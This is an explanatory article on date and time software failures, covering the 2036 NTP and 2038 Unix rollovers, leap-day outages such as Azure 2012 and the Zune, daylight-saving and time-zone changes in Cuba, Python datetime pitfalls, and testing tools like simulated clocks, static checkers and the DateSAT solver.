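NTP sends the time as an unsigned 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1900. The count will wrap round to zero on 7 February 2036, after 2³² seconds (49,710 days, 6 hours, 28 minutes and 16 seconds).

The wrap need not cause an error, because NTP works with differences between times. Suppose a computer's clock reads 4,294,967,290 seconds and the server, just past the rollover, sends 5. Subtracting gives −4,294,967,285, which is too low for 32-bit arithmetic, so the result also wraps. This adds 4,294,967,296 and gives 11, the number of seconds the computer is behind. The method works as long as the computer's clock starts within about 68 years of the right time, as the specification by Mills and colleagues requires.

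The risk is greater in simple devices that skip this method and convert the server's number directly to Unix time by subtracting 2,208,988,800, the number of seconds between 1900 and 1970. Just after the rollover, the server sends 0. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, 0 − 2,208,988,800 wraps to 2,085,978,496, which is the correct Unix time in February 2036. In signed 64-bit arithmetic, the result stays negative and represents 1 January 1900. A programmer who switches to 64-bit numbers to prepare for 2038 can therefore cause a failure in 2036, unless the code also allows for the new NTP cycle. SC Media's *Threat of year 2036 2038 vulnerabilities detailed* associates the 2036 problem with older versions of NTP.

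### The Unix rollover of 2038

Unix time no longer fits in a signed 32-bit integer from 03:14:08 UTC on 19 January 2038, when it reaches 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648 seconds. That is 24,855 days of 86,400 seconds plus 11,648 seconds, or 3 hours, 14 minutes and 8 seconds. The years 1970 to 2037 contain 24,837 days (68 years of 365 days plus 17 leap days), and the remaining 18 days lead to 19 January 2038.

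A clock that wraps round goes back to 13 December 1901, but some software stays at the latest time it can store instead. *Themis* (2026), which describes a tool for testing file systems, found this in ext2, an older Linux file system, with small 128-byte records. Any file time after the limit becomes 03:14:07 on 19 January 2038. Files saved in 2039 and 2040 would have the same time, so a backup program that compares times could not tell which was newer.

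A clock that shows 1901 can also cut a device off from other machines. Secure connections rely on certificates that are valid only between two dates, and in 1901 none of today's certificates would be valid yet. Kaspersky considers the spread of encryption and digital signatures a crucial difference between 2038 and 2000.

### What has moved to 64 bits

The main free operating systems have mostly switched to 64-bit time. Umbelino writes that 32-bit Linux systems are vulnerable if their kernel is older than version 5.6, from 2020. A new kernel is not enough, because programs and their shared libraries must agree on the size of a time value. If one passes eight bytes to another built to read four, the second reads the wrong data. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, therefore had to convert its packages together. It moved to 64-bit time in Debian 13, except on the oldest hardware it supports,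 according to The Register's *Debian isn't waiting for 2038 to blow up*.

FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, uses 64-bit time on everything except i386, the old 32-bit PC design. In *Do we have a plan for 2038?*, a discussion on its user forum, one member cites this as proof that the alarm is overdone and says nearly all major operating systems have dealt with the problem. Another replies that embedded devices are still at risk, and that backup software with the old limit cannot keep a backup for 15 years. The backup failure has been possible since January 2023.

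Both have a point. New computers are mostly safe, and the remaining risk is in old file formats, old programs and equipment that nobody updates. Umbelino, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, has tried to measure the part of this that is visible on the internet:

- Of about 1.5 million public NTP servers, roughly 200,000 disclosed enough detail to assess. Almost 60% of those, or nearly 120,000, ran 32-bit operating systems.
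- Of about 900,000 web servers running Apache on Debian, an estimated 76,000 are 32-bit. This estimate comes from the age of the software and Debian's statistics on its users' machines.
- About 500,000 devices run Boa, a small web server for routers, cameras and industrial equipment. Boa almost always runs on 32-bit systems, and its last official maintenance was in 2005.

These numbers count machines that might fail. A 32-bit computer with a recent kernel and rebuilt programs can be fine, and a 64-bit computer with an old database can fail. The NTP percentage may also be too high for servers in general, because badly maintained servers may be more likely to disclose their details. The scans also miss everything that is not connected to the internet, which Umbelino suspects may be the larger part. SecurityWeek reports that Umbelino has confirmed the fault in cars, routers, printers, smart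 TVs and alarms, but this does not establish how often any of them fail.

### Bringing the date forward

A device with the 2038 fault fails when its clock passes the limit, whatever the real date is. Anyone who can change the clock can therefore cause the failure now. Most devices accept the time from NTP or GPS without strong proof of where it came from, and some let a remote user change it without a password. Umbelino reports laboratory tests in which a false time crashed systems, corrupted logs and locked users out.

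Two notices from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describe clock faults in the gauges that monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations and other sites. CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025) states that the devices cannot handle Unix times beyond a certain point, and that an attacker could put them out of service by setting the clock past it. Dover had fixed versions ready. CISA's *Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025) states that the gauge's clock goes back to 13 December 1901, after which logins fail, past records become unavailable and leak detection stops. Veeder-Root acknowledged the fault but had no fix when the notice came out in October 2025.

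Umbelino reported both faults, so the notices are not independent discoveries, but the manufacturers' responses are good evidence that the faults are real. When CISA published, it knew of no public attacks that used these faults. The gauges are still realistic targets, because WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Urge Hardening Automatic Tank Gauge Systems* (2026) reports that attackers have broken into internet-exposed gauges in the United States and changed their settings.

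Updating the software removes the fault, and keeping a device off the public internet makes its clock harder for an attacker to reach. Monitoring can help where neither is possible. *Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures* (2026) proposes a detector for energy equipment that compares the change in a device's timestamps with the interval between its readings. A rollover to 1901 would show up as a 136-year discrepancy. Slow manipulation of the clock is harder to spot, so the detector adds up small discrepancies over time. It can raise an alarm, but the device still needs repair.

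Setting a clock forward is also the obvious way to test for the fault, and it works well for a single program. *Global coordination requirements for 2038-class rollover events* (2026), a technical paper from the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T), argues that laboratory tests are not enough for equipment in use because they cannot reproduce everything around it. The paper, which Umbelino co-edited, calls for tests under operating conditions, though these are difficult to run at a power station. It also calls for plans to limit the harm where full repair by the deadline is impossible.

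The ITU group responsible for the paper sent it to internet standards bodies in July 2026. In its covering statement, ITU-T's *LS on SG17 agreement on XSTP.epoch* (2026), the group asks where the resources will come from while organisations are also adopting AI and replacing their encryption. For physical equipment, the supply of technicians may matter as much as money. Umbelino roughly estimates that replacing 50,000 tank gauges would cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion and take three to six years. If it takes six years, the work would have to begin by January 2032.

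## Leap days, clock changes and time zones

A date can cause a failure even when it fits in its field, because the calendar is irregular. Some years have an extra day, some local days last 23 or 25 hours, and governments change the rules for local time, occasionally with a week's notice. A program that ignores these exceptions gives the right answer almost every day, so its mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

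### Leap days

The Gregorian calendar, now in general civil use, adds 29 February to every year divisible by 4, except years divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, 1900 was not, and 2100 will not be. Every 400 years contain 97 leap days, so the average year is 365.2425 days long, close to the solar year of about 365.2422 days.

*Leap year and the Zune* (2009) implements the leap-year rule in only seven lines of Python, and even a program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will be right from 1901 to 2099. The best-documented leap-day failures came from code that made mistakes when adding a year to a date or counting off days.

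### Microsoft Azure, 29 February 2012

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service. Customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and several can share one physical server. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) traces the outage to the guest agent, a program that runs inside each virtual machine. When a new virtual machine starts, its guest agent creates a certificate so that the server can send it encrypted secret keys. The certificate lasts a year, and the agent calculated the end date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the agent could not create the certificate and stopped running.

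Azure's automatic repairs then spread the fault. A program on the server, the host agent, waited 25 minutes for the guest agent to make contact and then restarted the virtual machine. After three failed attempts, or 75 minutes, it reported that the server's hardware was faulty. The software managing that cluster of about 1,000 servers then moved the virtual machines to other servers. There they needed new certificates, so their guest agents failed in the same way, and 75 minutes later the host agents reported those healthy servers as faulty too. When a cluster had lost a set number of servers this way, its software stopped automatic repairs and updates, which kept the fault from taking down the whole cluster.

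The problem began at 00:00 UTC. Many clusters were in the middle of a software update that night, so they hit the bug immediately and reached the limit at 01:15. Engineers found the bug at 02:38. At 02:55 they stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which Microsoft had never done before. By 13:23 they had restored these functions in most clusters. Most applications that used several virtual machines stayed available, though some had less capacity.

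The repair caused another outage. In seven clusters that had only just begun the update, engineers went back to an older host agent but packaged it with a networking component made for the newer one. They tested this package on one server, where the virtual machines started normally, but nobody checked whether those machines could reach the network. At 10:47 they installed it on every server in the seven clusters at once, which disconnected all the virtual machines there, including those the leap day had not affected. Azure was fully working again at 10:15 on 1 March, more than 34 hours after the fault began.

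Either 28 February or 1 March 2013 would have worked as the end date. "A year after 29 February" has no single correct meaning, so a programmer has to choose one, and two programmers in the same company may choose differently.

### The Zune, 31 December 2008

The Zune was Microsoft's portable music player. On 31 December 2008, most or all of the 30-gigabyte models with recent firmware froze, according to Microsoft's *hello w0rld0*, a developer's blog post. During startup, the player worked out the year from the number of days since the beginning of 1980. The code, which apparently came from the chip maker Freescale Semiconductor, appears in Make's *Cause of ZUNE leapyear problem* (2008). It starts with the year 1980 and the full day count, and repeats the following for as long as more than 365 days remain:

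- In an ordinary year, subtract 365 days and go on to the next year.
- In a leap year, if more than 366 days remain, subtract 366 and go on to the next year.

Neither instruction covers a leap year with exactly 366 days remaining. 31 December 2008 was day 10,593, counting 1 January 1980 as day 1. The loop correctly removed 10,227 days for 1980 to 2007, which left 366. The table shows what happened next, along with the results for the days before and after.

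| Date | Days left when the loop reaches 2008 | More than 365? | More than 366? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2008 | 365 | No | Not checked | Loop ends, year is 2008 |
| 31 December 2008 | 366 | Yes | No | Nothing changes, loop repeats forever |
| 1 January 2009 | 367 | Yes | Yes | Subtracts 366, loop ends, year is 2009 |

Restarting the player did not help because the loop ran during startup. Owners had to wait until the next day. *Leap year and the Zune* predicted that any player still in use would freeze again on 31 December 2012.

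The Zune's code applied the leap year rule correctly, including the exceptions for century years. It also worked on 29 February 2008, when the loop reached 2008 with 60 days left and ended normally. According to a reader's comment on Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, the same source file contained an almost identical routine without the bug.

The last day of a leap year is a risk for any program that assumes years have 365 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Happy leap day* (2024) recounts that an aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down abruptly in the first seconds of 31 December 1996 and suffered damage.

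### 29 February 2024

Leap days were still causing failures in 2024, fifteen years after the Zune froze. *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (Johnson-Pint, 2024) ranks dozens of reported failures by the harm they did. The worst involved payments. Self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting cards, and the head of Invenco, which supplied the payment terminals, confirmed a leap-year fault. The outage lasted more than 10 hours and forced some stations to close, according to Government Technology's *Where did leap day break self-pay gas pumps?*. In Sweden, terminals at the grocery and pharmacy chain ICA could not process cards, and the company also blamed a leap-day bug.

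Other failures on the list were less costly but varied:

- Street lights in Paris went out at midnight, and workers took several hours to restore them by hand.
- Offices in parts of Japan had trouble issuing driving licences.
- The security company Sophos warned that its products could cause certificate problems on computers started that day.
- The racing game EA Sports WRC crashed whenever a player opened it.

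Phoenix, a set of tools for building websites, had the same bug as Azure. Its certificate generator tried to set an expiry date of 29 February 2025. Teller, a financial software company, also had a leap-year bug in its certificate code, which prevented new customers from downloading a certificate they needed.

Another example comes from an online forum post about software for marriage certificates in China, where the minimum age is 20 for women and 22 for men. Subtracting 20 years from 29 February 2024 gives 29 February 2004, a real date, but subtracting 22 years gives 29 February 2002, which never existed. If the post is accurate, the program could have checked brides' ages but failed when checking grooms' ages.

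The evidence for these cases is uneven. Invenco and ICA admitted their faults, and Johnson-Pint reproduced a few of the smaller ones, but the marriage case depends on one anonymous post. Johnson-Pint separately lists failures that may only have coincided with the leap day. The city of Zürich, for example, paid its employees twice that February, but the payroll date was the 26th.

### Hours that happen twice or not at all

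Daylight saving time creates irregular days twice a year. When clocks go back, an hour of local time happens twice, and when they go forward, an hour never happens. Florida repeats the hour from 1:00 to 2:00 a.m., as Vasquez (2026), in *Cuba and Florida Set to Adjust Clocks in November*, describes. Cuba makes its changes around midnight, and time.now lists two recent ones:

| UTC | Clock in Havana | Offset from UTC |
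|---|---|---|
| 04:30, 2 November 2025 | 00:30 | −4 hours |
| 05:30, 2 November 2025 | 00:30 again | −5 hours |
| 04:59, 8 March 2026 | 23:59 on 7 March | −5 hours |
| 05:00, 8 March 2026 | 01:00 | −4 hours |

In Havana, a scheduler that starts a job whenever the local clock reads 00:30 would have run it twice on 2 November 2025 and not at all on 8 March 2026. Running a backup twice does no harm, but a repeated billing job can charge every customer twice. Some schedulers compensate for clock changes, so programmers have to check whether theirs does. Cuba's clock changes are especially awkward because many programs represent a day by the time 00:00, which did not exist in Havana on 8 March 2026.

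Clock changes also cause errors in calculated durations. Suppose a phone company bills by subtracting local times. A 20-minute call that began at 00:50 on 2 November, before the clock went back, ended at 00:10 and appears to have lasted −40 minutes. A 20-minute call that began at 23:50 on 7 March, before the clock went forward, ended at 01:10, and the customer pays for 80 minutes.

The same arithmetic can affect treatment in a hospital. If a patient must wait at least four hours between doses and receives one at 22:00 on 7 March, the clock will read 02:00 after only three hours. In November, a nurse could give a drug at 00:50 and record a reaction 15 minutes later, at 00:05. Sorting the record by time would then put the reaction before the drug.

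Storing the UTC offset with each local time removes the ambiguity, because 00:30 at UTC−4 and 00:30 at UTC−5 are different moments. The offset does not help with a time that the clock change skips, such as 00:30 on 8 March. Software has to reject an appointment booked for that time or move it, and two programs that move it in different directions will record different times for it.

### A week's notice in Cuba

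The hour after midnight was due to repeat again in Havana on 1 November 2026. But on 24 October, the government announced that Cuba would stay on summer time, UTC−4, until 7 November 2027. Xinhua's *Cuba extends daylight saving time to counter impact from U.S. blockade* (2026) attributes the decision to an electricity shortage and gives an expected saving of 126 megawatts at the evening peak.

Phones and computers take their clock changes from a stored copy of the time-zone database, so every device needed an updated copy. 14ymedio's *Ni los teléfonos obedecen al Gobierno cubano* (2026) reports that a user alerted the database's public mailing list on the day of the announcement, and one of the database's specialists confirmed the official notice two days later. The new version came out on 27 October, which left manufacturers five days to distribute it. Google said the decision had come too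 late for it to update Android in time, and Microsoft promised a correction for Windows during November.

On the morning of 1 November, many phones and computers in Cuba were an hour slow. Cubadebate's *¿Tu teléfono atrasó la hora este 1 de noviembre?* (2026) explains that most phones went back from UTC−4 to UTC−5 because they still held the old rule. Cubadebate is a state outlet, and the independent outlet 14ymedio gives the same cause. ETECSA, the state telephone company, said it had successfully adjusted its own network (Salinas, 2026, *ETECSA Offers Guidance Following Time Change Confusion*).

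ETECSA told customers to turn off automatic time and move the clock forward an hour. This corrects the display but makes the phone's UTC wrong. At 08:00 in Havana, UTC was 12:00, and a phone with the old rule showed 07:00. If its owner changed that to 08:00, the phone would still use the old five-hour offset and calculate UTC as 13:00. Sign-in codes that change every 30 seconds would then fail, and messages could carry times in the future. Google instead advised Cubans to select a time zone that stays at UTC−4, such as Puerto Rico's. This changes the offset without changing the phone's UTC.

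Cubadebate advised readers to correct the hour and then turn automatic time back on. That would probably bring back the wrong hour on a phone with the old rule, and the same article warned that some devices might change again. A phone that never receives the new rule will show the right time from 14 March 2027, when the old rule moves it forward to UTC−4. But it will be an hour fast from that date if its owner has set the clock forward by hand and left it that way.

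Some customers also reported losing mobile data. Salinas reports that one got it back after correcting the clock, but 14ymedio quotes others who still had no connection after changing their settings and restarting. The wrong hour may not have been the only fault that morning.

Earlier notice gives manufacturers more time, though people and businesses still have to install the updates. IANA published British Columbia's new rule in April 2026, more than six months before clocks there would otherwise have gone back. The day before that date, experts quoted in The Canadian Press' *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) still warned of missed surgeries and late deliveries. The headline of Ali (2026), *How some B.C. residents feel about permanent DST amid tech issues*, suggests that at least some problems occurred in the following days.

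Lebanon gave even less notice than Cuba. On Thursday 23 March 2023, officials postponed a clock change due that Sunday. Political and religious authorities disagreed about the decision, and on Sunday the country had two times (L'Orient Today, *The daylight saving debacle*, 2023). The government reversed the decision within days. Faster updates could not have solved this, because no single rule matched the time everyone in Lebanon was using during the dispute.

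### The F-22 and the date line

Local time also changes from place to place, with the largest jump at the International Date Line, where the date changes by a day. In February 2007, twelve US Air Force F-22 fighters turned back on their way from Hawaii to Okinawa, Japan. According to a popular account, their computers failed because they crossed the date line.

The official statements give much less detail. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) reports that the Air Force found a problem in the navigation software, that every aircraft returned safely, and that a senior commander called the problem "a minor issue". *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), the Air Force's own account, says that engineers corrected the software and ten of the aircraft reached Okinawa the following weekend. When FlightGlobal asked about rumours that the date line was responsible, the Air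 Force declined to discuss specific systems or locations, citing operational security.

Time magazine names the date line as the cause without attributing the claim to anyone, though it cites Air Force officials for faults in GPS and communications that began about a third of the way through the flight. The most dramatic version comes from Don Shepperd, a retired general, who said on CNN that "all systems dumped" at the line. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints the transcript, in which Shepperd does not say where he got the information.

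The position roughly fits a fault at the date line, which is about 22 degrees of longitude west of Hawaii, or 30% of the roughly 74 degrees to Okinawa. However, longitude also changes there, from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, and iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that this was the cause. Software often stores western longitudes as negative numbers, so the longitude of an aircraft flying west across the line goes from about −180 to 180. A program that subtracts one from the other calculates a movement of almost 360 degrees. A longitude error is more plausible than a calendar fault because GPS time does not change at the date line, but nobody has publicly confirmed either explanation.

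The accounts differ even on the date of the flight. Cole and Time put it on 10 February, and Johnson on 11 February. Johnson was writing from Okinawa, where it was probably already the 11th when the aircraft turned back, so the date line may at least explain this difference.

### Testing with a simulated clock

Ordinary tests use today's date or a few fixed dates that a programmer chose. A daily test runs on 29 February only once in 1,461 days, and on the last day of a leap year just as rarely. The Zune went on sale in November 2006, so 2008 was its first leap year and no owner could have encountered the bug earlier. Many companies also set their servers to UTC, which has no daylight saving, so tests on those servers never pass through a repeated or missing local hour.

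Programmers can catch many of these failures early with a simulated clock, which replaces the instruction that reads the current time with one that returns any date they choose. They can then test next February in a few seconds. In a test with the date set to 29 February 2012, Azure's guest agent would have failed on its first attempt to create a certificate. After the outage, Microsoft promised better tests for time-related bugs and better tools for finding them in code without running it.

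A programmer who tested the Zune only on 29 February would have missed the bug. It is practical to test a small routine like the Zune's on all 146,097 days of the 400-year calendar cycle. The test also needs a time limit, because an endless loop does not report an error.

Simulated clocks work less well for faults that involve several programs. A test of the guest agent alone would have revealed the bad certificate but not the false reports of broken hardware. To see those, Microsoft would have had to run a whole test cluster with its date set to 29 February for more than 75 minutes. Changing a machine's real clock tests more of its software but can disturb unrelated programs. Johnson-Pint gives the example of Citrix, whose video software crashed on the 2024 leap day. As a workaround, Citrix suggested setting the computer's date to 1 March, which could have side effects elsewhere.

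Testers can't find some faults by changing the date alone. If longitude caused the F-22 failure, they would have had to simulate the aircraft's position to find it. A simulated clock would not have revealed the Cuban problem either, because a phone tested on 23 October with its date set to 1 November would have correctly gone back an hour under the rules then in force. Manufacturers had five days to distribute Cuba's new rule. Testers can prepare for such changes by inventing a zone rule and measuring how long it takes to reach every device.

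## Surveys of date and time bugs in code

Famous incidents are a poor guide to which date and time mistakes programmers make most often. To study ordinary mistakes, Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, examined 151 date and time bugs and their fixes from open-source Python projects on GitHub. They knew of no earlier systematic study of such bugs in real software.

The researchers sorted the bugs by the concept involved (such as time zones or leap years), by what the code was doing with the date, and by the underlying mistake. They also assessed how serious the bugs were, how easy they were to detect, and how large a change fixed them. They found that:

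- Time zones caused more bugs than any other concept.
- In most cases the program had built a date or time value incorrectly, so later calculations could be sound and still give a wrong answer.
- Programmers had often misunderstood the library they were using, especially its defaults and its behaviour in unusual cases.
- Most bugs lay inside a single function, and a few lines of simple changes fixed them.

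A bug that takes two lines to fix can take years to find. Cui, Tiwari and Padhye (2026), two of whom also worked on the survey, write in *DateSAT* that date bugs often escape ordinary testing because they depend on rare cases. They cite a fault in the US patent office's software that appears to have given more than 27,000 patents a legally wrong expiry date. The software didn't crash, and nobody noticed the fault until an outside researcher did.

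### A time with a zone and a time without one

Python's standard type for dates and times, datetime, has two forms. An "aware" value includes a time zone and identifies one moment. A "naive" value, such as 09:00 on 10 February, has no time zone and could refer to a different moment in each time zone. Both forms have the same type, so a programmer can't tell from a function's return type which form it will return.

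Shallow Thoughts' *A More Time Zone Tolerant datetime Class*, a programmer's blog post, describes a crash that this caused on a website that tracks bills in the New Mexico legislature. The program stopped at this line:

```
if self.last_action_date > self.scheduled_date.replace(tzinfo=None):
```

Python evaluates the right-hand side first. It copies the bill's scheduled date, removing any time zone but keeping the clock reading, so 09:00 in New Mexico becomes 09:00 with no time zone. Python then tries to check whether the date of the last action is later than this copy. The last action's date has a time zone, and Python raises an error when a program checks whether a time with a zone (an "aware" time) is later than one without (a "naive" time).

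The programmer had presumably removed the zone from the value on the right because the value on the left used to have none. The line worked until something upstream began to supply a zone. The blog post calls this kind of change "a hidden time bomb", since the program crashes only when it next compares or subtracts the values.

Removing the time zone from both times stops the crash but can give a wrong answer. For example, if the last action was at 15:00 UTC, which is 08:00 in New Mexico in winter, it came an hour before a hearing at 09:00 local time that day. Without zones, the program compares 15:00 with 09:00 and puts the action six hours after the hearing. Keeping both zones is safer, because Python then converts the two times to UTC before comparing them.

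A programmer can also add the missing time zone, but has to know which one is right. *Normalize datetime values to UTC in blog plugin* (perpil, 2024) fixed a similar fault in a tool for building documentation websites by marking its blog dates as UTC, and the project accepted the change a day later. The comparison now works, but if a writer in Vancouver enters 20:00 without a zone in November, the software treats it as eight hours earlier than the writer meant.

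Even timezone-aware values can give wrong durations. *Ten Python datetime pitfalls, and what libraries are (not) doing about it* points out that Python's datetime arithmetic ignores daylight saving time. On the night the clocks go forward, 22:00 to 07:00 is eight hours, but Python calculates nine if both values use the same zone. If they use different zones, Python converts them to UTC first and gets the right answer. Few people would guess this rule, and it illustrates the library misunderstandings that Tiwari and colleagues found.

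### Leap seconds and rollovers are rarer than they look

Time zones rank first in the survey, partly because software handles them whenever it exchanges times with someone in another place, and many places change their clocks twice a year. Their bugs can affect people one at a time, as when a program gives customers the wrong delivery time. Leap seconds and rollovers caused several of the most famous failures. Leap seconds are much rarer than time zone problems, but each one occurs everywhere at the same instant, so the failures it causes happen together and make news.

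The choice of Python also affects the ranking. Python's datetime treats every day as 86,400 seconds long and rejects 23:59:60. Python's integers have no fixed size, so they don't overflow at 2,147,483,647. The leap-second faults of 2012 and 2017 were in the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, and in a Go program at Cloudflare. A sample of Python projects would contain few leap-second or overflow faults even if they were common in operating systems and network equipment. The survey is therefore good evidence that time zones cause more trouble than leap seconds in ordinary applications, but weak evidence about whether the same is true in operating systems and network equipment.

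The sample also includes only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed in public. A crash like the bill tracker's points to the faulty line, while a report that is off by an hour may go unnoticed for years, so the survey probably contains too many crashes and too few silent errors. It may also make repairs look easier than they are, because it excludes bugs that nobody managed to fix. Banks, airlines and hospitals keep most of their code private, and their bugs may differ. Finally, an error rate cannot be calculated from the 151 bugs without a count of the code they came from.

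### Time servers during the 2016 leap second

Researchers studying leap seconds have measured machines that they chose in advance. Time servers warn computers of a leap second at the end of the month through the leap indicator, a field in every NTP reply. Strowes's *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* checked whether servers in the NTP pool, a large public collection of time servers, gave this warning. It used measurements from RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices operated by the European internet registry.

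Some servers never gave the warning. Stratum 1 servers, which take the time directly from a reference clock such as a GPS receiver, did better than at the previous leap second in 2015. Among servers at strata 2 and 3, which get their time from other servers, a smaller share gave a warning before 31 December than in 2015.

After the leap second, about 2% of the servers were still announcing a leap second, now for the end of January 2017. A computer that followed one of these servers would have added a nonexistent second. The share had been higher in 2015. Strowes also found servers that kept good time through the event, continued to announce a leap second afterwards, and then inserted it minutes or hours late.

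RIPE's older Atlas anchors, which are larger measuring stations, were also late. They should have stepped their clocks back at the leap second but ran a second fast for up to two hours. Their logs showed that they had received no warning from their time servers, which had received none from the NTP pool. Each machine in the chain added its own delay, so the anchors did not detect that their clocks differed from the servers' until more than an hour after the leap second. They then waited to see whether the difference would last, as NTP software normally does, before correcting it as an ordinary error.

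Most of the other anchors took up to about 18 hours to get back to the right time because RIPE had configured them to adjust gradually so that no timestamp would repeat.

Strowes also examined BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. The number of BGP updates per 30-second interval rose sharply just after the leap seconds of 2015 and 2016. Cisco had documented a bug that made some of its routers crash and restart at the leap second, which is a plausible cause because restarting routers produce BGP updates. However, Strowes had not yet traced the updates to particular networks, and the same pattern did not appear at earlier leap seconds.

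The 2% is the share of servers that gave a false warning. Most of the harm from a leap second happens in programs that use the time, and nobody has made a similar count for those programs.

### Checkers that read the code

Because so many of the bugs were small and alike, Tiwari and colleagues suggest that static checkers could find common types of serious date bug, and that software might fix them automatically. A static checker looks for risky patterns in code without running it. Several checkers already have rules for dates.

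Ruff, Astral's Python checker, has a rule that warns when code creates a datetime without a time zone (Astral's *call datetime without tzinfo*). A similar rule covers dates that a program reads from text (Astral's *call datetime strptime without zone*). Both rules check the point where code creates a value, which is where most of the surveyed bugs arose. Neither would flag the bill tracker's faulty line, because that line removes the zone from an existing value. A programmer can also silence both rules by marking every time as UTC, even when some are in other zones.

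*Unchecked return value for time conversion function* describes a leap-year rule for C and C++ in CodeQL, GitHub's code checker. The rule finds code that converts a date without checking whether the conversion function reported a failure. The function can report one when it receives a date that does not exist, such as the 29 February 2013 behind the Azure outage.

In *The java.time bugs that don't throw exceptions*, Carlsen-Phelan and Jimbo introduce the newest rules, eight for Java from their employer, Sonar. One covers durations calculated from local times without time zones, which can look plausible but produce a wrong bill. Another covers code that reads the real clock directly, which makes the code hard to test with a simulated clock.

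These rules all target known mistakes, and programmers can apply them to a large amount of code with little effort. It is unclear how many bugs they would prevent. After reading the bugs in their sample, Tiwari and colleagues judged that checkers could help, but no published trial appears to have run the rules on a similar sample and counted the bugs they caught and the false alarms.

### Generated tests and date solvers

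Another approach is to generate test dates automatically. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a statement that should always be true, and a tool tries many inputs to find one that makes it false. Cui and colleagues show how this can miss a date bug. They had ChatGPT write two Python functions to decide whether an event falls within 18 months of a starting date. The functions look equivalent, but they disagree for a start on 31 March 2025 and an event on 30 September 2026:

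| Step | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2025 to September 2026 is 18 months | 31 March 2025 plus 18 months is 31 September 2026 |
| 2 | Day 30 comes before day 31, so the last month is incomplete, leaving 17 | That date does not exist, so the library uses 30 September |
| 3 | 17 is less than 18 | 30 September is not before 30 September |
| Result | Inside the window | Outside the window |

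Either answer could be right, depending on the contract or law the program is meant to follow. A company that replaced one function with the other would unknowingly change some customers' deadlines.

Cui and colleagues used Hypothesis, a popular Python tool for property-based testing, to compare the functions on 10,000 random pairs of dates and found no difference. The functions disagree for only six or seven starting dates a year, each paired with a single event date. If a tool picked both dates uniformly at random from a 200-year range, 10,000 pairs would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including a disagreement. Testing every pair in the calendar's 400-year cycle would take more than 21 billion tests.

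DateSAT finds the difference in 0.023 seconds. The programmer writes down the rules of both functions and adds the condition that their results differ. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then either finds dates that meet all the conditions or proves that there are none. CrossHair, an existing tool that follows Python's own date code step by step, found nothing in 300 seconds.

Translating the calendar into whole-number arithmetic is the difficult part, because adding a month and then subtracting it may not return the original date. Adding a month to 31 January 2020 gives 29 February, and subtracting a month from that gives 29 January. If DateSAT stores a date as a year, month and day, adding months is easy, but adding 15 days takes 15 steps, each with a check for the end of the month. If it stores a count of days from 1 March 2000, adding 15 days is one addition, but adding months means converting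 to a calendar date and back. Starting the year in March simplifies the conversion by putting the leap day at the end. A hybrid method uses whichever form suits the next operation.

The best single method, a hybrid, solved 93.3% of 800 test problems with a limit of 20 seconds each. Choosing a method for each problem raised this to 94.8%. Cui and colleagues took the problems from language models, a random generator and legal texts, so the results measure how well DateSAT solves date problems, not how many bugs it would find in real programs. DateSAT also doesn't support times of day or time zones, so it can't handle the largest group of bugs in the survey. The developers of Hypothesis and CrossHair have begun to build its methods into their tools.

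### Language models as testers and programmers

Language models can also write tests, but a model may be wrong about the correct answer. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) includes a test that an AI agent wrote for dateutil, the date library in the second function above. The test required Easter to fall on a Sunday in March or April. The agent reported an error for 2480, when dateutil puts Orthodox Easter on 5 May, and proposed a change that would reject such dates.

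The library was right, and the proposed fix would have introduced a bug. Orthodox churches calculate Easter in the Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the Gregorian calendar in 2480, so their date of 19 April that year is 5 May in the Gregorian calendar. Orthodox Easter also fell on 5 May in 2024.

An agent can more easily tell whether date code is wrong when a written standard defines the correct behavior. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can find and fix bugs by themselves, includes a bug from luxon, a JavaScript date library. The standard for dates in email allows the zone abbreviation UT, for Universal Time, but luxon treated dates with that abbreviation as invalid. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures test-writing on 365 bugs that its designers planted in Python libraries. Five of the 40 libraries handle dates, and the most common type of planted bug is a boundary or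 off-by-one error, similar to the mistake at the end of September.

Much less is known about the date code that models write for ordinary users. No published study appears to have counted its bugs or compared them with those in human-written code. Carlsen-Phelan and Jimbo say that AI coding tools tend to choose Java's type for local times without a zone because it is simpler, and that they rarely use a replaceable clock for testing. That would fit the survey's findings about human programmers, but the article cites no measurements, and Sonar sells a product that catches these mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) says that models learn from code containing human errors and that their own bugs often follow the same patterns, which is a general reason to expect such mistakes.

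ChatGPT's two functions are a small piece of direct evidence. Each is reasonable by itself, but problems arise when a programmer assumes that both handle "18 months" the same way. A model that writes different parts of a large program at different times could easily use both approaches.

Giving a model a date solver may help it answer questions about dates. Cui and colleagues asked language models whether a company could make a certain US tax election 500 days after it first bought shares in another company. The deadline is about eight and a half months after the acquisition date, but that date can be up to a year after the first purchase, so the answer is yes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both answered no. Larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered correctly but took longer and cost more. With access to DateSAT, Sonnet wrote the tax rules as date constraints,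 ran the solver and got the right answer. This was a single question, and the method depends on the model translating the law correctly.

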